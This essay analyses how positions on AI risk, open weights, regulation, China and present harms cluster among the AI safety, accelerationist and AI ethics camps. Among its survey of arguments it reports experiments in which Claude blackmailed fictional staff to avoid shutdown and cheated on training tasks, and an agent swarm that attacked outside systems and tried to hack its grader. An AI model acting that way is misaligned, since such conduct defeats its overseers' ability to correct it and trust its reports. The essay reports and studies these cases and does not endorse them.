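# How the AI safety, accelerationist and AI ethics camps bundle their positions

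## What it means for opinions to come as a package

The debate over artificial intelligence (AI) concerns how capable the technology will become, what harm it does or might do, and who should control it. Many people who take part in it professionally belong to a camp, which is a network of people and organisations who share assumptions about AI, recognise each other as allies, and share funding, events or forums. Members also tend to hold a package, a set of positions on separate issues that usually go together. For example, someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction often wants limits on which models the public can download and which chips American companies can sell to China.

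A person's opinion about extinction risk has no obvious connection to their opinions about downloadable models or chip exports. The chance of extinction depends on how future machines will behave. Downloadable models raise questions about monopoly, scientific scrutiny and misuse, and chip sales are a matter of trade and military rivalry. A person could consistently fear extinction and want every model open to inspection, so that more people can look for its faults. Another could think extinction a fantasy and still want to keep advanced chips out of China for military reasons. People who share a goal can also disagree about policy. In *A guide to the AI tribes*, Justen describes AI safety advocates who want strict limits on chip exports so that the United States will beat China, and technology investors close to the Trump administration who want to sell chips freely for the same reason. UnHerd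 (2025) reported that Silicon Valley accelerationists were using the same rivalry to argue against regulation.

### Three camps and six issues

People in the AI safety camp think advanced AI could cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control, and that preventing this should take priority. The camp grew out of LessWrong, an online forum on rationality, and effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. It widened in 2023, when eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined its warnings.

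Accelerationists think that faster AI development will bring enormous benefits and that regulation is the greater danger. Their name comes from effective accelerationism, a movement that began on Twitter in late 2022. A group of investors and officials around President Trump has since adopted their outlook.

The AI ethics camp focuses on the harm AI systems already do and the companies responsible. It began in the mid-2010s with research on racial and other bias in automated systems, and its leading figures include Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini. It now overlaps with a broader left-leaning opposition to AI in its current form.

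These short histories follow Justen, who works for a centre for AI journalism. The centre receives money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that has put more than $530 million into reducing risks from advanced AI. Justen's guide is not the only source for the three-way division, however. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* also separates people worried about far-future dangers, people alarmed by what chatbots and deepfakes are doing now, and people focused on business revenue or national security. The division is still a simplification. In *The AI safety debate is confusing*, McQue (2026) describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, and Justen warns that a person's rough affiliation doesn't show exactly what they believe.

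Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, argue that the familiar picture of ethics researchers against safety researchers relies on stereotypes, because the two groups overlap, disagree internally and leave many people out. They also argue that it matters how tightly opinions are packaged. When opinions line up with group membership, which political scientists call ideological sorting, people pigeonhole their opponents more easily, and fewer people are left who can explain one group's views to the other.

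Six issues allow a comparison of the packages:

- Catastrophic risk: how likely AI is to cause a disaster on a very large scale. The extreme case is existential risk, meaning extinction or an equally permanent loss of human control.
- Timelines: when AI will match or exceed people at most intellectual work.
- Open weights: whether developers should release a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can download, run and modify it.
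- Regulation: what governments should require of AI developers, and in the United States also whether federal law should override the AI laws of the states (preemption).
- Competition with China: how far rivalry should shape policy, above all through export controls, which are government limits on selling advanced chips or models abroad.
- Present harms: how much weight to give to discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and the misuse of creative work.

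The first two are forecasts, the next three are policy choices, and the last is largely a question of priorities. A forecast can be a reason for a policy, so we should expect some connection between them. It is less clear why the same people would support two policies with different purposes, or why people who believe in short timelines would give lower priority to harms that exist on any timeline.

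### Constraint

The standard vocabulary for describing how opinions come as a package is from Converse's (1964) essay on American voters, *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*. Converse defined a belief system as a set of ideas and attitudes held together by some form of constraint, and he gave constraint two meanings.

Static constraint is how well an observer who knows one of a person's attitudes could guess the others that person holds at the same time. In Converse's example, an American who opposes expanding Social Security is probably a conservative, and probably also opposes nationalising private industries and a steeply progressive income tax. Any single guess can be wrong, so constraint comes in degrees.

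Dynamic constraint is the probability that a person who changes one opinion will have to adjust another to match. Suppose an advocate of urgent AI regulation becomes convinced that human-level AI is fifty years away. If the advocate then sees regulation as less urgent, the two opinions are dynamically constrained rather than just held by the same person.

The difference matters for the AI debate because people on all sides look for cruxes, disagreements that would change the positions resting on them if they were settled. A crux requires dynamic constraint. A strong correlation between fear of extinction and support for export controls does not show that settling the first question would change anyone's mind about the second. In experiments, Coppock and Green's *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* found that changing people's views on one issue did little to change their views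 on others, even among political elites.

### How to put a number on it

Converse measured static constraint with a coefficient called gamma. In a made-up example, two groups of 100 people answer two yes-or-no questions: whether AI poses a serious risk of extinction, and whether governments should restrict open weights.

| | Restrict open weights | Do not restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Group A: extinction is a serious risk | 40 | 10 |
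| Group A: it is not | 10 | 40 |
| Group B: extinction is a serious risk | 30 | 20 |
| Group B: it is not | 20 | 30 |

Gamma compares people in pairs. Take two members of Group A who disagree on both questions. The pair is concordant if the person who fears extinction is also the one who favours restriction, and discordant if it is the other way round. Each of the 40 people in the top left cell forms a concordant pair with each of the 40 in the bottom right, which makes 1,600 pairs. The two cells of 10 yield 100 discordant pairs. Pairs who agree on either question do not count. Gamma is the difference between the two totals divided by their sum:

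Group A: (1600 − 100) / (1600 + 100) = 0.88

Group B: (900 − 400) / (900 + 400) = 0.38

The coefficient runs from −1 to +1, with 0 for no association. Someone who knew only each person's view on extinction would correctly guess their view on open weights for 80 of the 100 people in Group A and 60 in Group B. Tossing a coin would give about 50 correct guesses, so a gamma of 0.38 is a fairly modest improvement on chance. Gamma also tends to be larger than the ordinary correlation coefficient, which would be 0.60 for Group A and 0.20 for Group B.

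Converse still had a reason to prefer gamma. Some opinions are ordered, so that anyone who holds the stronger one also holds the weaker one. Suppose 30 people want both safety testing and a halt to AI development, 40 want only testing, 30 want neither, and nobody wants a halt without testing. Gamma for this group is 1 because there are no discordant pairs, even though 40 people gave different answers to the two questions.

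### Candidates and voters in 1958

Converse used this measure to compare candidates for the United States Congress in 1958 with a cross-section of that year's electorate. Both groups answered questions on four domestic issues (employment, aid to schools, federal housing, and fair treatment of Black Americans in jobs) and three foreign ones (economic aid, military involvement abroad, and isolationism). He also recorded their party preference. The average coefficients, ignoring plus and minus signs, were as follows.

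| Average gamma | Candidates | Electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Within domestic issues | .53 | .23 |
| Between domestic and foreign issues | .25 | .11 |
| Within foreign issues | .37 | .23 |
| Between issues and party | .39 | .11 |

The candidates' opinions were more closely connected than the voters' in every row. Even the candidates' lowest average, for the link between domestic and foreign policy, was slightly above the voters' highest. Voters' party preference had hardly any connection with their positions on the issues.

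The links also differed in direction. Candidates who favoured federal aid to schools were likely to favour an active role abroad as well, since both were liberal positions at the time, and the coefficient was .35. Among voters the coefficient was −.17, meaning that those who favoured one were slightly less likely to favour the other. Someone who assumed that voters combined these opinions as politicians did would have predicted their views less accurately than someone who assumed no connection.

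Converse acknowledged weaknesses in the comparison. The two groups did not answer identical questions. Voters said whether Washington ought to give towns money for schools if they needed it, while candidates chose between federal grants and leaving schools to state and local government. Converse also conceded that an average of gammas has little statistical meaning and offered it as a rough summary. Still, the gap appears without averaging. Voters showed a stronger link than candidates in the same direction on only three of the 28 pairs of items, and by at most .08.

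### What to expect for AI

Converse thought the choice of elite and issues hardly mattered. He expected the same contrast if the elite were newspaper editors or political writers, or if clergy and their congregations were asked about religious controversies. If the same holds for AI, the answers of people who work on AI policy should correlate across the six issues more strongly than the public's answers. Later research gives some support to his view of the public. According to Coppock and Green, several studies find more constraint among American voters now than in 1958, but still less than among elites, and a 2019 estimate put the share of the American public with statically constrained opinions at roughly 20 to 40 per cent.

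The prediction doesn't cover which positions will go together. Converse held that constraint comes less from logic than from social life, and people who expect advanced AI soon could in principle have opposed export controls rather than supported them. A tight package is also no more likely to be correct than a loose one. For example, a voter who fears AI, is indifferent to China and likes free software may have thought carefully about all three.

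He also allowed for an exception that could turn out to apply to AI. He argued that when questions visibly concern one social group, the public's answers may be more closely related than an elite's, because many people answer them all according to their feelings about that group. His evidence was a single pair of questions about Black Americans, on school desegregation and on fair treatment in jobs and housing. The coefficient was .57 for voters, the highest for any pair in the voter data, and .31 for the candidates, whose version of the schools question also involved federal aid. If voters come to judge every AI proposal by whether it helps or hurts technology billionaires, their opinions could become highly constrained without depending on any view about timelines or open weights.

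Constraint is hard to measure in camps because it shows up only in a population whose members disagree. In a survey of the AI safety camp alone, where nearly everyone takes extinction seriously, the answers would vary too little to predict anything, and gamma could be near zero however firmly the members held their package. The correlation appears only when the sample includes several camps. But a researcher who recruits only well-known representatives of rival camps, and leaves out people who mix positions, will find more constraint than exists among AI professionals at large. Converse had less of this problem because the candidates in his sample qualified by running for office.

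### Who counts as an elite

Studies of AI opinion use "elite" for at least three kinds of people, and Converse's finding applies to some of them more than others.

Camp leaders are the researchers, executives and advocates whose arguments others repeat. *AI discourse analyzed*, an exploratory project on the Effective Altruism Forum, gathered some 400,000 posts from about 740 influential Twitter accounts. It used an AI model to summarise each account's views, then sorted the summaries into five groups. Accounts in one group doubt that human-level AI is near and want attention paid to present harms. Those in another see openness as the way to both safety and progress. These look like packages, but the method doesn't measure how strongly the views correlate, and condensing hundreds of posts into one summary may make an account's views seem more consistent than they were. A survey, *Why do Experts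 Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), comes closer to measuring constraint. It found two clusters of correlated beliefs among AI experts, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. This is static constraint, but mostly among beliefs about what AI is and how dangerous it is, so it remains unclear how well those beliefs predict a position on chip sales.

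Public officials are the closest match by occupation to Converse's candidates. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in the United States in 2022 and 2023 on the effects and regulation of AI. But a county official may have firm and consistent opinions on taxes and schools and have spent very little time on AI. Converse's elites were all interested in the subject they were asked about, and an official who isn't interested in AI may answer much as other voters do.

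The third usage of "elite" refers to social position. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between hypothetical regulations, and classed as elite those who combined high education, high income and a managerial or professional job. Elite respondents favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did, and favored government over technology companies as the rule-maker more strongly. Most of them have no part in the AI debate. The elite whose packages need explaining are the people who shape that debate by profession or prominence, including officials who work on AI policy but not a well-paid dentist with no role in it. The study also compares average preferences, and two groups can have different averages even when their members' opinions are equally constrained.

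## The AI safety camp's positions and the case for them

The AI safety camp grew out of a community that wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible. In the 1990s the Extropians, an online mailing list, attracted people who hoped technology would remove the biological and political limits on human life. Justen quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the list's best-known members, as saying in 1998 that the first priority was to reach the Singularity, the point at which machines overtake people, because it would solve humanity's problems. By 2001 Yudkowsky was working on how to make a superhuman machine benevolent, and he never found an answer that satisfied him. LessWrong developed from his blog and the Extropians' interests.

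Effective altruists took up AI risk later and for a different reason. They first focused on extreme poverty, but many of their leading thinkers came to believe that the interests of future people matter too, and extinction would prevent all of those people from existing. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the movement's richest institution, was sceptical at first. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a harsh critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, and the foundation made AI risk an official focus only in 2016.

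Two public statements in 2023 brought many more people into the camp. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. The Center for AI Safety then published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. As the camp grew, it also took up mass unemployment, concentrated power and child safety, which have much less to do with extinction.

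### From superintelligence to extinction

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published *The Problem*, a full statement of the argument. It starts from the claim that AI progress won't stop at the human level. Machines have often surpassed the best people soon after becoming able to do a task at all. For example, AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to outplaying any human in three days. Computers also run faster than brains, and AI can help improve AI. MIRI therefore expects human-level AI to lead quickly to artificial superintelligence, AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity, including science and war.

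MIRI also claims that a superintelligence would pursue goals, meaning that it would keep acting to produce particular outcomes, whether or not it had desires or feelings. The chess program Stockfish does this when it adapts to its opponent's moves and keeps playing to win. Companies want AI that can finish long, complicated projects, and MIRI argues that this takes the same persistence. People who try to switch off such a system or change its goal are obstacles, because the system is less likely to reach its present goal if they succeed.

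Developers can't yet choose those goals reliably. They train a model by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, so AIs are, in MIRI's words, "grown" rather than designed. Many different internal goals could produce the same good behaviour in training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste once led people to good food but now leads them to junk food. MIRI distinguishes outer alignment, which is choosing a goal that a superintelligence could safely pursue, from inner alignment, which is getting any chosen goal into the system. It considers both problems unsolved and inner alignment more fundamental.

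The last claim is that a failure would be irreversible. A superintelligence with almost any unintended goal could use the energy and matter that people need to live, and would have a reason to remove anyone able to build a rival. Engineers usually learn by trying, failing and trying again. But a system too weak to take over may behave well because it has no alternative, so tests on it don't show what a stronger system would do if it could take over.

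MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90 per cent unless governments respond aggressively. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kraus (2025) recalls in a review of the book that Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy in 2022, ostensibly as an April Fool's joke, and described survival as unattainable. MIRI is less fatalistic in *The Problem*, where it argues that policy could still avert the catastrophe.

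A probability above 90 per cent is hard to get from a chain of uncertain steps. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides a similar argument into six premises. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance of all six being true would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, each would need a probability of about 98 per cent. MIRI's confidence makes more sense alongside its view that many paths lead to the same catastrophe, so people wouldn't be safe just because one of those paths was ruled out.

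### Would a superintelligence seek power?

The most disputed step is from having a goal to seeking power at humanity's expense. It relies on instrumental convergence, the idea that an agent will usually do better with more resources and with nobody able to switch it off, whatever its final goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of this thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one. More money would help with almost any project, but most people with projects don't rob banks. Similarly, even if power would be useful to an AI, whether it would take enough to disempower everyone also depends on how single-mindedly it pursues its goal and what else it cares about.

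Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes a similar objection in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He accuses pessimists of mistaking "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. He thinks the argument depends on an unstated assumption that a model focuses on one narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers, however, have found that models absorb a wide range of humanlike motivations and personalities from human writing, and later training seems to select among these more than it creates a new goal.

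MIRI's text contains a reply, which is that training for long and difficult tasks produces single-mindedness, since a system that loses track of its purpose won't finish them. Amodei accepts that models become more coherent as they take on longer work. MIRI would also give little weight to good behaviour in current models, because they have no real chance to take over. But if good behaviour in weak systems is no evidence of safety, it is hard to see what could count against MIRI's theory before superintelligence exists.

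Bad behaviour in current models gives some support to both MIRI's account and Amodei's. Amodei reports that when experimenters told Claude they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees in charge of the shutdown, which is roughly what MIRI's account predicts. In another experiment, Claude cheated on training tasks after being told not to, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling the model that cheating was allowed. This looks more like a fragile self-image than a fixed goal, which fits Amodei's account better.

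Amodei thinks training is unpredictable enough that some models will develop coherent, destructive behaviour for one reason or another, and that this would be an existential danger in a very capable system. His argument doesn't rely on a general law about power-seeking, but it supports only the claim that the risk is real, not that catastrophe is nearly certain. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the focus on rogue AI has misled people, because many find that scenario implausible and so dismiss existential risk altogether. He thinks the more basic danger is that superintelligence would make catastrophic technologies easier to create, whoever controls it.

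### Stopping development or building carefully

The camp's main internal dispute is over what to do in the meantime. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, describes two groups. People in one think superintelligence is inevitable and want their own company or country to build it first, and safely. People in the other think nobody should race to build it. Members of both signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but they split over a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. Tegmark invited the heads of the leading American AI companies to sign the 2025 statement, and none did. He belongs to the second group, and the first would probably describe its position differently.

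MIRI wants an effective worldwide ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built without killing everyone. As a first step, it proposes that governments create an "off switch" by tracking the relevant hardware, confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites, and preparing to shut that work down. MIRI thinks learning to align a superintelligence could take several generations of researchers.

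Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, its benefits would be great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He hopes that Anthropic can improve the whole industry by example, because rivals copy safety practices that help it attract staff and customers. He calls this a "Race to the Top", which he says does not mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to build AI as well as a race to make it safe, and that its safety standards are too low to justify this.

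The split partly follows the camp's two lineages. According to Justen, people around Yudkowsky tend to see Anthropic as a hypocrite, while people around Open Philanthropy tend to see it as the cautious company that might prevent disaster. The second group also has closer ties to the company. Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Karnofsky now works there.

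Amodei later moved some way towards the other side. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), which preceded *Part 2*, argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. He still thought a pause in 2023 would have been pointless, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. But AI had since begun to speed up the development of its successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to its task and tried to hack the program grading its work. He estimated that even an extra year or two, if used well by researchers, could greatly reduce the risk.

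On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next system. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay would last at least six weeks, mainly to improve alignment and protect the model's weights from theft. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company was moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment projects.

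Those who want development to stop were mostly unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow down to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate by the forecasting group AI Futures Project that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day wait would do more, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it. These figures come from the group's own model of AI progress, and such forecasts are very uncertain.

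Why would people who fear the same catastrophe disagree about stopping? One reason is that a company's decision to stop depends on how dangerous it thinks AI is, as well as on how it expects its rivals to react. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the announcement on LessWrong, where a commenter defended Anthropic's position with rough numbers. Suppose AI turns out well with a probability of 80 per cent if Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60 per cent if a rival does. Quitting the race then looks like a bad bet. But this leaves out the chance, p, that quitting would persuade the others to stop too. If a general pause raised the probability of a good outcome to 95 per cent, stopping would be the better choice when

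0.95p + 0.60(1 − p) > 0.80

or when p is above 57 per cent. Someone who shares MIRI's view of the danger would use much lower numbers. If humanity's chances were 10 per cent with a careful company in front and 5 per cent otherwise, stopping would be better whenever p was above about 6 per cent. The 95, 10 and 5 per cent are invented for illustration, but they show that two people could agree on how rivals would react and still disagree about whether to stop.

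A company might also pause without permanently giving up its place. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company halt capabilities work, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody else pauses. If that kept the chance of a good outcome at 75 per cent after a failed pause, the threshold in the first example would drop from 57 to 25 per cent.

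Irving was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who had argued in *Against SURA* that people at AI companies shouldn't simply stop unilaterally and raise awareness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, notes that Alexander still supports a global pause, and Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes his second choice, a pause among the most safety-minded companies. Even this dispute is therefore limited to what to do if both fail. In that case, Alexander would want the careful companies to stay ahead, use their lead to work on safety, and release their AI just before the others catch up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that any group convinced of its own goodness could reason the same way, and that the plan is in practice no different from open jingoism.

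### What the argument implies for the six issues

The camp's position on catastrophic risk is the conclusion of its argument, but the camp's short timelines are a separate forecast, because a superintelligence built in 2090 could be just as deadly as one built in 2028. Short timelines make the problem more urgent because they leave less time to solve alignment. MIRI and Amodei hardly differ on them. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls a timeline of two or five years unsurprising and one of more than twenty surprising, while Amodei thought in January 2026 that AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners across most fields could be one or two years away.

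The case for limits on open weights needs two further premises. One is that a release can't be undone. If a company discovers that a model on its own servers can help someone make a biological weapon, it can block the requests or withdraw the model, but it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. The other is that defences lag behind attacks. Amodei believes this about biology, because a pathogen spreads by itself while vaccines and treatments take organisation. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where he thinks defence might keep up. Someone could therefore accept the whole argument about superintelligence and still support releasing a model that is useful to hackers but not to bioterrorists. MIRI's off switch gives a different reason for limits, because a government can't easily shut down an advanced model that people are running on hardware it doesn't monitor. The later discussion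 of who should control AI covers the evidence on both premises.

Support for regulation follows if companies won't take enough care voluntarily and rules do more good than harm. Amodei points out that the filters Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons account for nearly 5 per cent of the cost of running some models, so a competitor could save money by going without them. In January he favoured starting with transparency laws such as California's SB 53 and adding stricter rules if the evidence of danger grew. By November he wanted compulsory testing, a government power to block dangerous models, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to build the next one. Tegmark associates the companies' side with voluntary commitments, which no longer fits Amodei well. His change of position also looks like dynamic constraint, because he says faster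 progress and the Hugging Face incident convinced him that development had to slow. But this is only one person's explanation of his own views, and he runs a company with commercial interests in the rules.

Opposition to preemption is less closely tied to the argument, since someone who fears extinction could welcome preemption by a strict enough federal law. Mowshowitz and Amodei both want states to remain free to pass stronger safety laws. Amodei argues that the situation is too urgent for a federal law to limit how strict state laws can be.

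The same fear leads to different policies on China. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would kill whoever built it, so it makes no difference which country wins, and governments should stop treating AI as a contest. Amodei thinks it matters a great deal who wins, because an authoritarian state could use AI to make its rule permanent or to dominate other countries. His support for export controls also depends on short timelines. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes his argument that China is several years behind in producing advanced chips, and that the critical period for AI will probably fall within those years. If human-level AI were fifty years away, China would have time to catch up and the controls would achieve much less.

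The two sides also disagree about how much time alignment needs, and the right China policy depends on the answer. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If an extra year or two is enough, a lead protected by export controls could provide much of that time. Lifland thinks the work will take many years, which no American lead can provide, so he wants the United States to pause first and try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

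The camp has traditionally given present harms lower priority. A high risk of extinction justifies this only if the number of lives at stake, including future ones, outweighs the certainty of harm today, and if attention to one problem comes at the expense of the other. AI ethics researchers dispute the last point in particular. In practice, the camp's priorities have become less distinct since 2023. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei's warning that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Amodei also treats a present harm as evidence about a future one, doubting that companies that have been negligent about models sexualising children will do any better at keeping powerful AI under control.

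## The accelerationist camp's positions and the case for them

Accelerationism about AI began on Twitter as an argument from physics. In May 2022 a user under the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a name that plays on effective altruism. According to the podcast Bankless, Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded an AI startup called Extropic. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the response to the announcement as a mixture of praise, criticism and confusion. Justen dates e/acc's emergence as a movement to late 2022.

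The movement's founding text is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published that July. They begin with a theory that matter exposed to a flow of energy tends to rearrange itself in ways that capture and disperse more of that energy. They see life as one result of this tendency and intelligence as another, because intelligent creatures are better at finding resources. They call capitalism a form of intelligence too, since competition moves resources to the organisations that use them best. They aim to follow the "will of the universe" by helping civilisation grow and capture more energy.

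They also use a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which says that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. Suppose, for example, that three equally large companies grow by 0, 10 and 20 per cent a year. After one year the fastest-growing company is also the largest, so the size-weighted average growth rate rises from 10 to about 10.6 per cent, even though each company is still growing at the same rate. If all three had grown by 10 per cent, the average would have stayed at 10. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that regulation slows progress because it makes organisations more alike. But the theorem applies to whatever grows fastest, which could be a company that sends spam.

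Physics is also a weak basis for an obligation. A reader illustrated this in a comment under the notes with a story about a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer, on the grounds that the universe wills her nutrients to return to the ecosystem. Thermodynamics describes the direction of a process but not its speed, so it can't show that acceleration is desirable.

The notes are most radical about people. Jezos and bayeslord have "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and Jezos calls himself a post-humanist. They think intelligence must move to other materials to spread to the stars, and they compare people who want to keep it in human form to those who once put the Earth at the centre of the universe. They expect conscious beings to win the evolutionary competition, though they give no evidence for this, so they aren't worried that unconscious machines will replace them.

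### From e/acc to the Tech Right

Marc Andreessen, who helped create early web browsers and co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), brought a milder version to a much larger audience. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, listed Beff Jezos and bayeslord first among his "patron saints", and he had "e/acc" in his Twitter handle, according to 404 Media. He kept the movement's faith in markets, its desire for more energy and its picture of technology and capitalism as an endless spiral, but dropped the thermodynamics and the indifference to human survival. The manifesto describes the spiral as perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is" and looks forward to a population of 50 billion or more.

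Andreessen wrote that techno-optimism was neither left-wing nor right-wing, but he later supported Donald Trump. An encyclopedia article on the *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* cites a New York Times report that President Biden's proposed tax on billionaires led Andreessen to switch. As other investors also moved towards Trump, the e/acc label faded. According to Justen, use of the label peaked in 2024, and its outlook survives in what he calls the Tech Right.

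The investor David Sacks did most to bring this group into government. He co-hosts *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors, and spent the first year of Trump's second term as the president's adviser on AI. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) summarises his programme as moving fast, removing regulation, and treating China rather than catastrophe as the main threat. Sacks has left the White House but co-chairs the president's science council, whose members include Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg and another *All-In* host. In May 2026, officials alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model considered reviewing new models for 90 days before release. Sacks and industry leaders warned that this was far too long, and Trump weakened the plan.

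The Tech Right therefore kept Andreessen's opposition to regulation and gave it a national purpose. Andreessen's manifesto had praised American strength but also called technology the work of "a virtual United Nations of talent". Basu reports that some people at AI companies fear the alliance with Trump will make any warning about catastrophic risk look like opposition to the president.

### Growth and the cost of delay

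The camp's case starts with economic growth. Andreessen argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Since populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he concludes that lasting growth has to come from technology. Technology lets people produce more with less, which lowers prices and leaves them with money for other things. He credits better crops with ending famines and vaccines with controlling epidemics. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 per cent of the economic value they create, while the rest goes to everyone else.

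Critics say Marc Andreessen treats growth and goodness as the same thing in his Techno-Optimist Manifesto. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared the manifesto with MIRI's *The Problem* and a statement by an AI ethics institute. They found that the manifesto treats market success as moral legitimacy and dismisses people who worry about inequality or safety as Luddites or communists. One defence, *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, replies that innovation raises productivity, which raises everyone's income in the long run. Andreessen adds that growth pays for welfare programmes and research. They have a good case about the last two centuries as a whole, but it doesn't follow that every new technology is worth having. Lead made petrol work better in engines but poisoned children, and governments were right to ban it.

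If AI would bring large benefits, delaying it means people go without them for longer. Andreessen says slowing AI down will lead to deaths, and calls deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He assumes that AI would save those lives and ignores the lives it might take, but someone who believes AI carries some risk of extinction can also argue against delay. Suppose advanced AI would prevent 40 million deaths a year, about two-thirds of the current total. A ten-year delay would then mean 400 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average, so the delay would have to lower the risk by more than five points to save more lives than it lost. For a one-year delay, the threshold would be half a point.

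The 40 million figure is invented, but the calculation shows that a person can take extinction seriously and still oppose a long pause that would do little to prevent it. The calculation counts only people alive today. Effective altruists who also count future generations would accept a long delay for a far smaller reduction in risk. An accelerationist can reply that nobody can predict what a delay would do to the distant future. An accelerationist can also reply that machines would carry on civilisation if they replaced people, but this argument depends on the post-human values of early e/acc and won't persuade anyone who wants humans to survive.

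### Markets and regulators

The camp argues that even a well-meaning government wouldn't know how to direct AI. Andreessen relies on Friedrich Hayek's argument that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of buyers and sellers. Prices combine what they know, and no central planner can collect it all. Jezos and bayeslord add that regulators have to use models simple enough for people to understand, and that an official at the top can be corrupt or receive bad information. This is a serious problem for a technology with as many uses as AI, because a regulator would have to guess in advance which uses will matter.

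But Hayek's argument works best when buyers and sellers bear the consequences of their choices. If a company sells a model that helps a customer start an epidemic, the victims had no part in the sale, and the price doesn't reflect the harm to them. Accelerationists can answer that societies usually learn to make technology safe by using it. Cars, aircraft and anaesthetics became safer as people saw what went wrong and fixed it. That answer conflicts with MIRI's claim that the first serious failure with a superintelligence would be the last, so the value of learning by use depends on whether people will survive AI's failures.

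Excessive caution can also do harm that few people notice. Andreessen's main example is nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but the United States never built that many. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that a new technology should wait until its safety is clear, and thinks the failure may be the worst Western mistake of his lifetime. Reactors could have prevented deaths from coal smoke, but most of those deaths don't make the news the way a reactor accident does.

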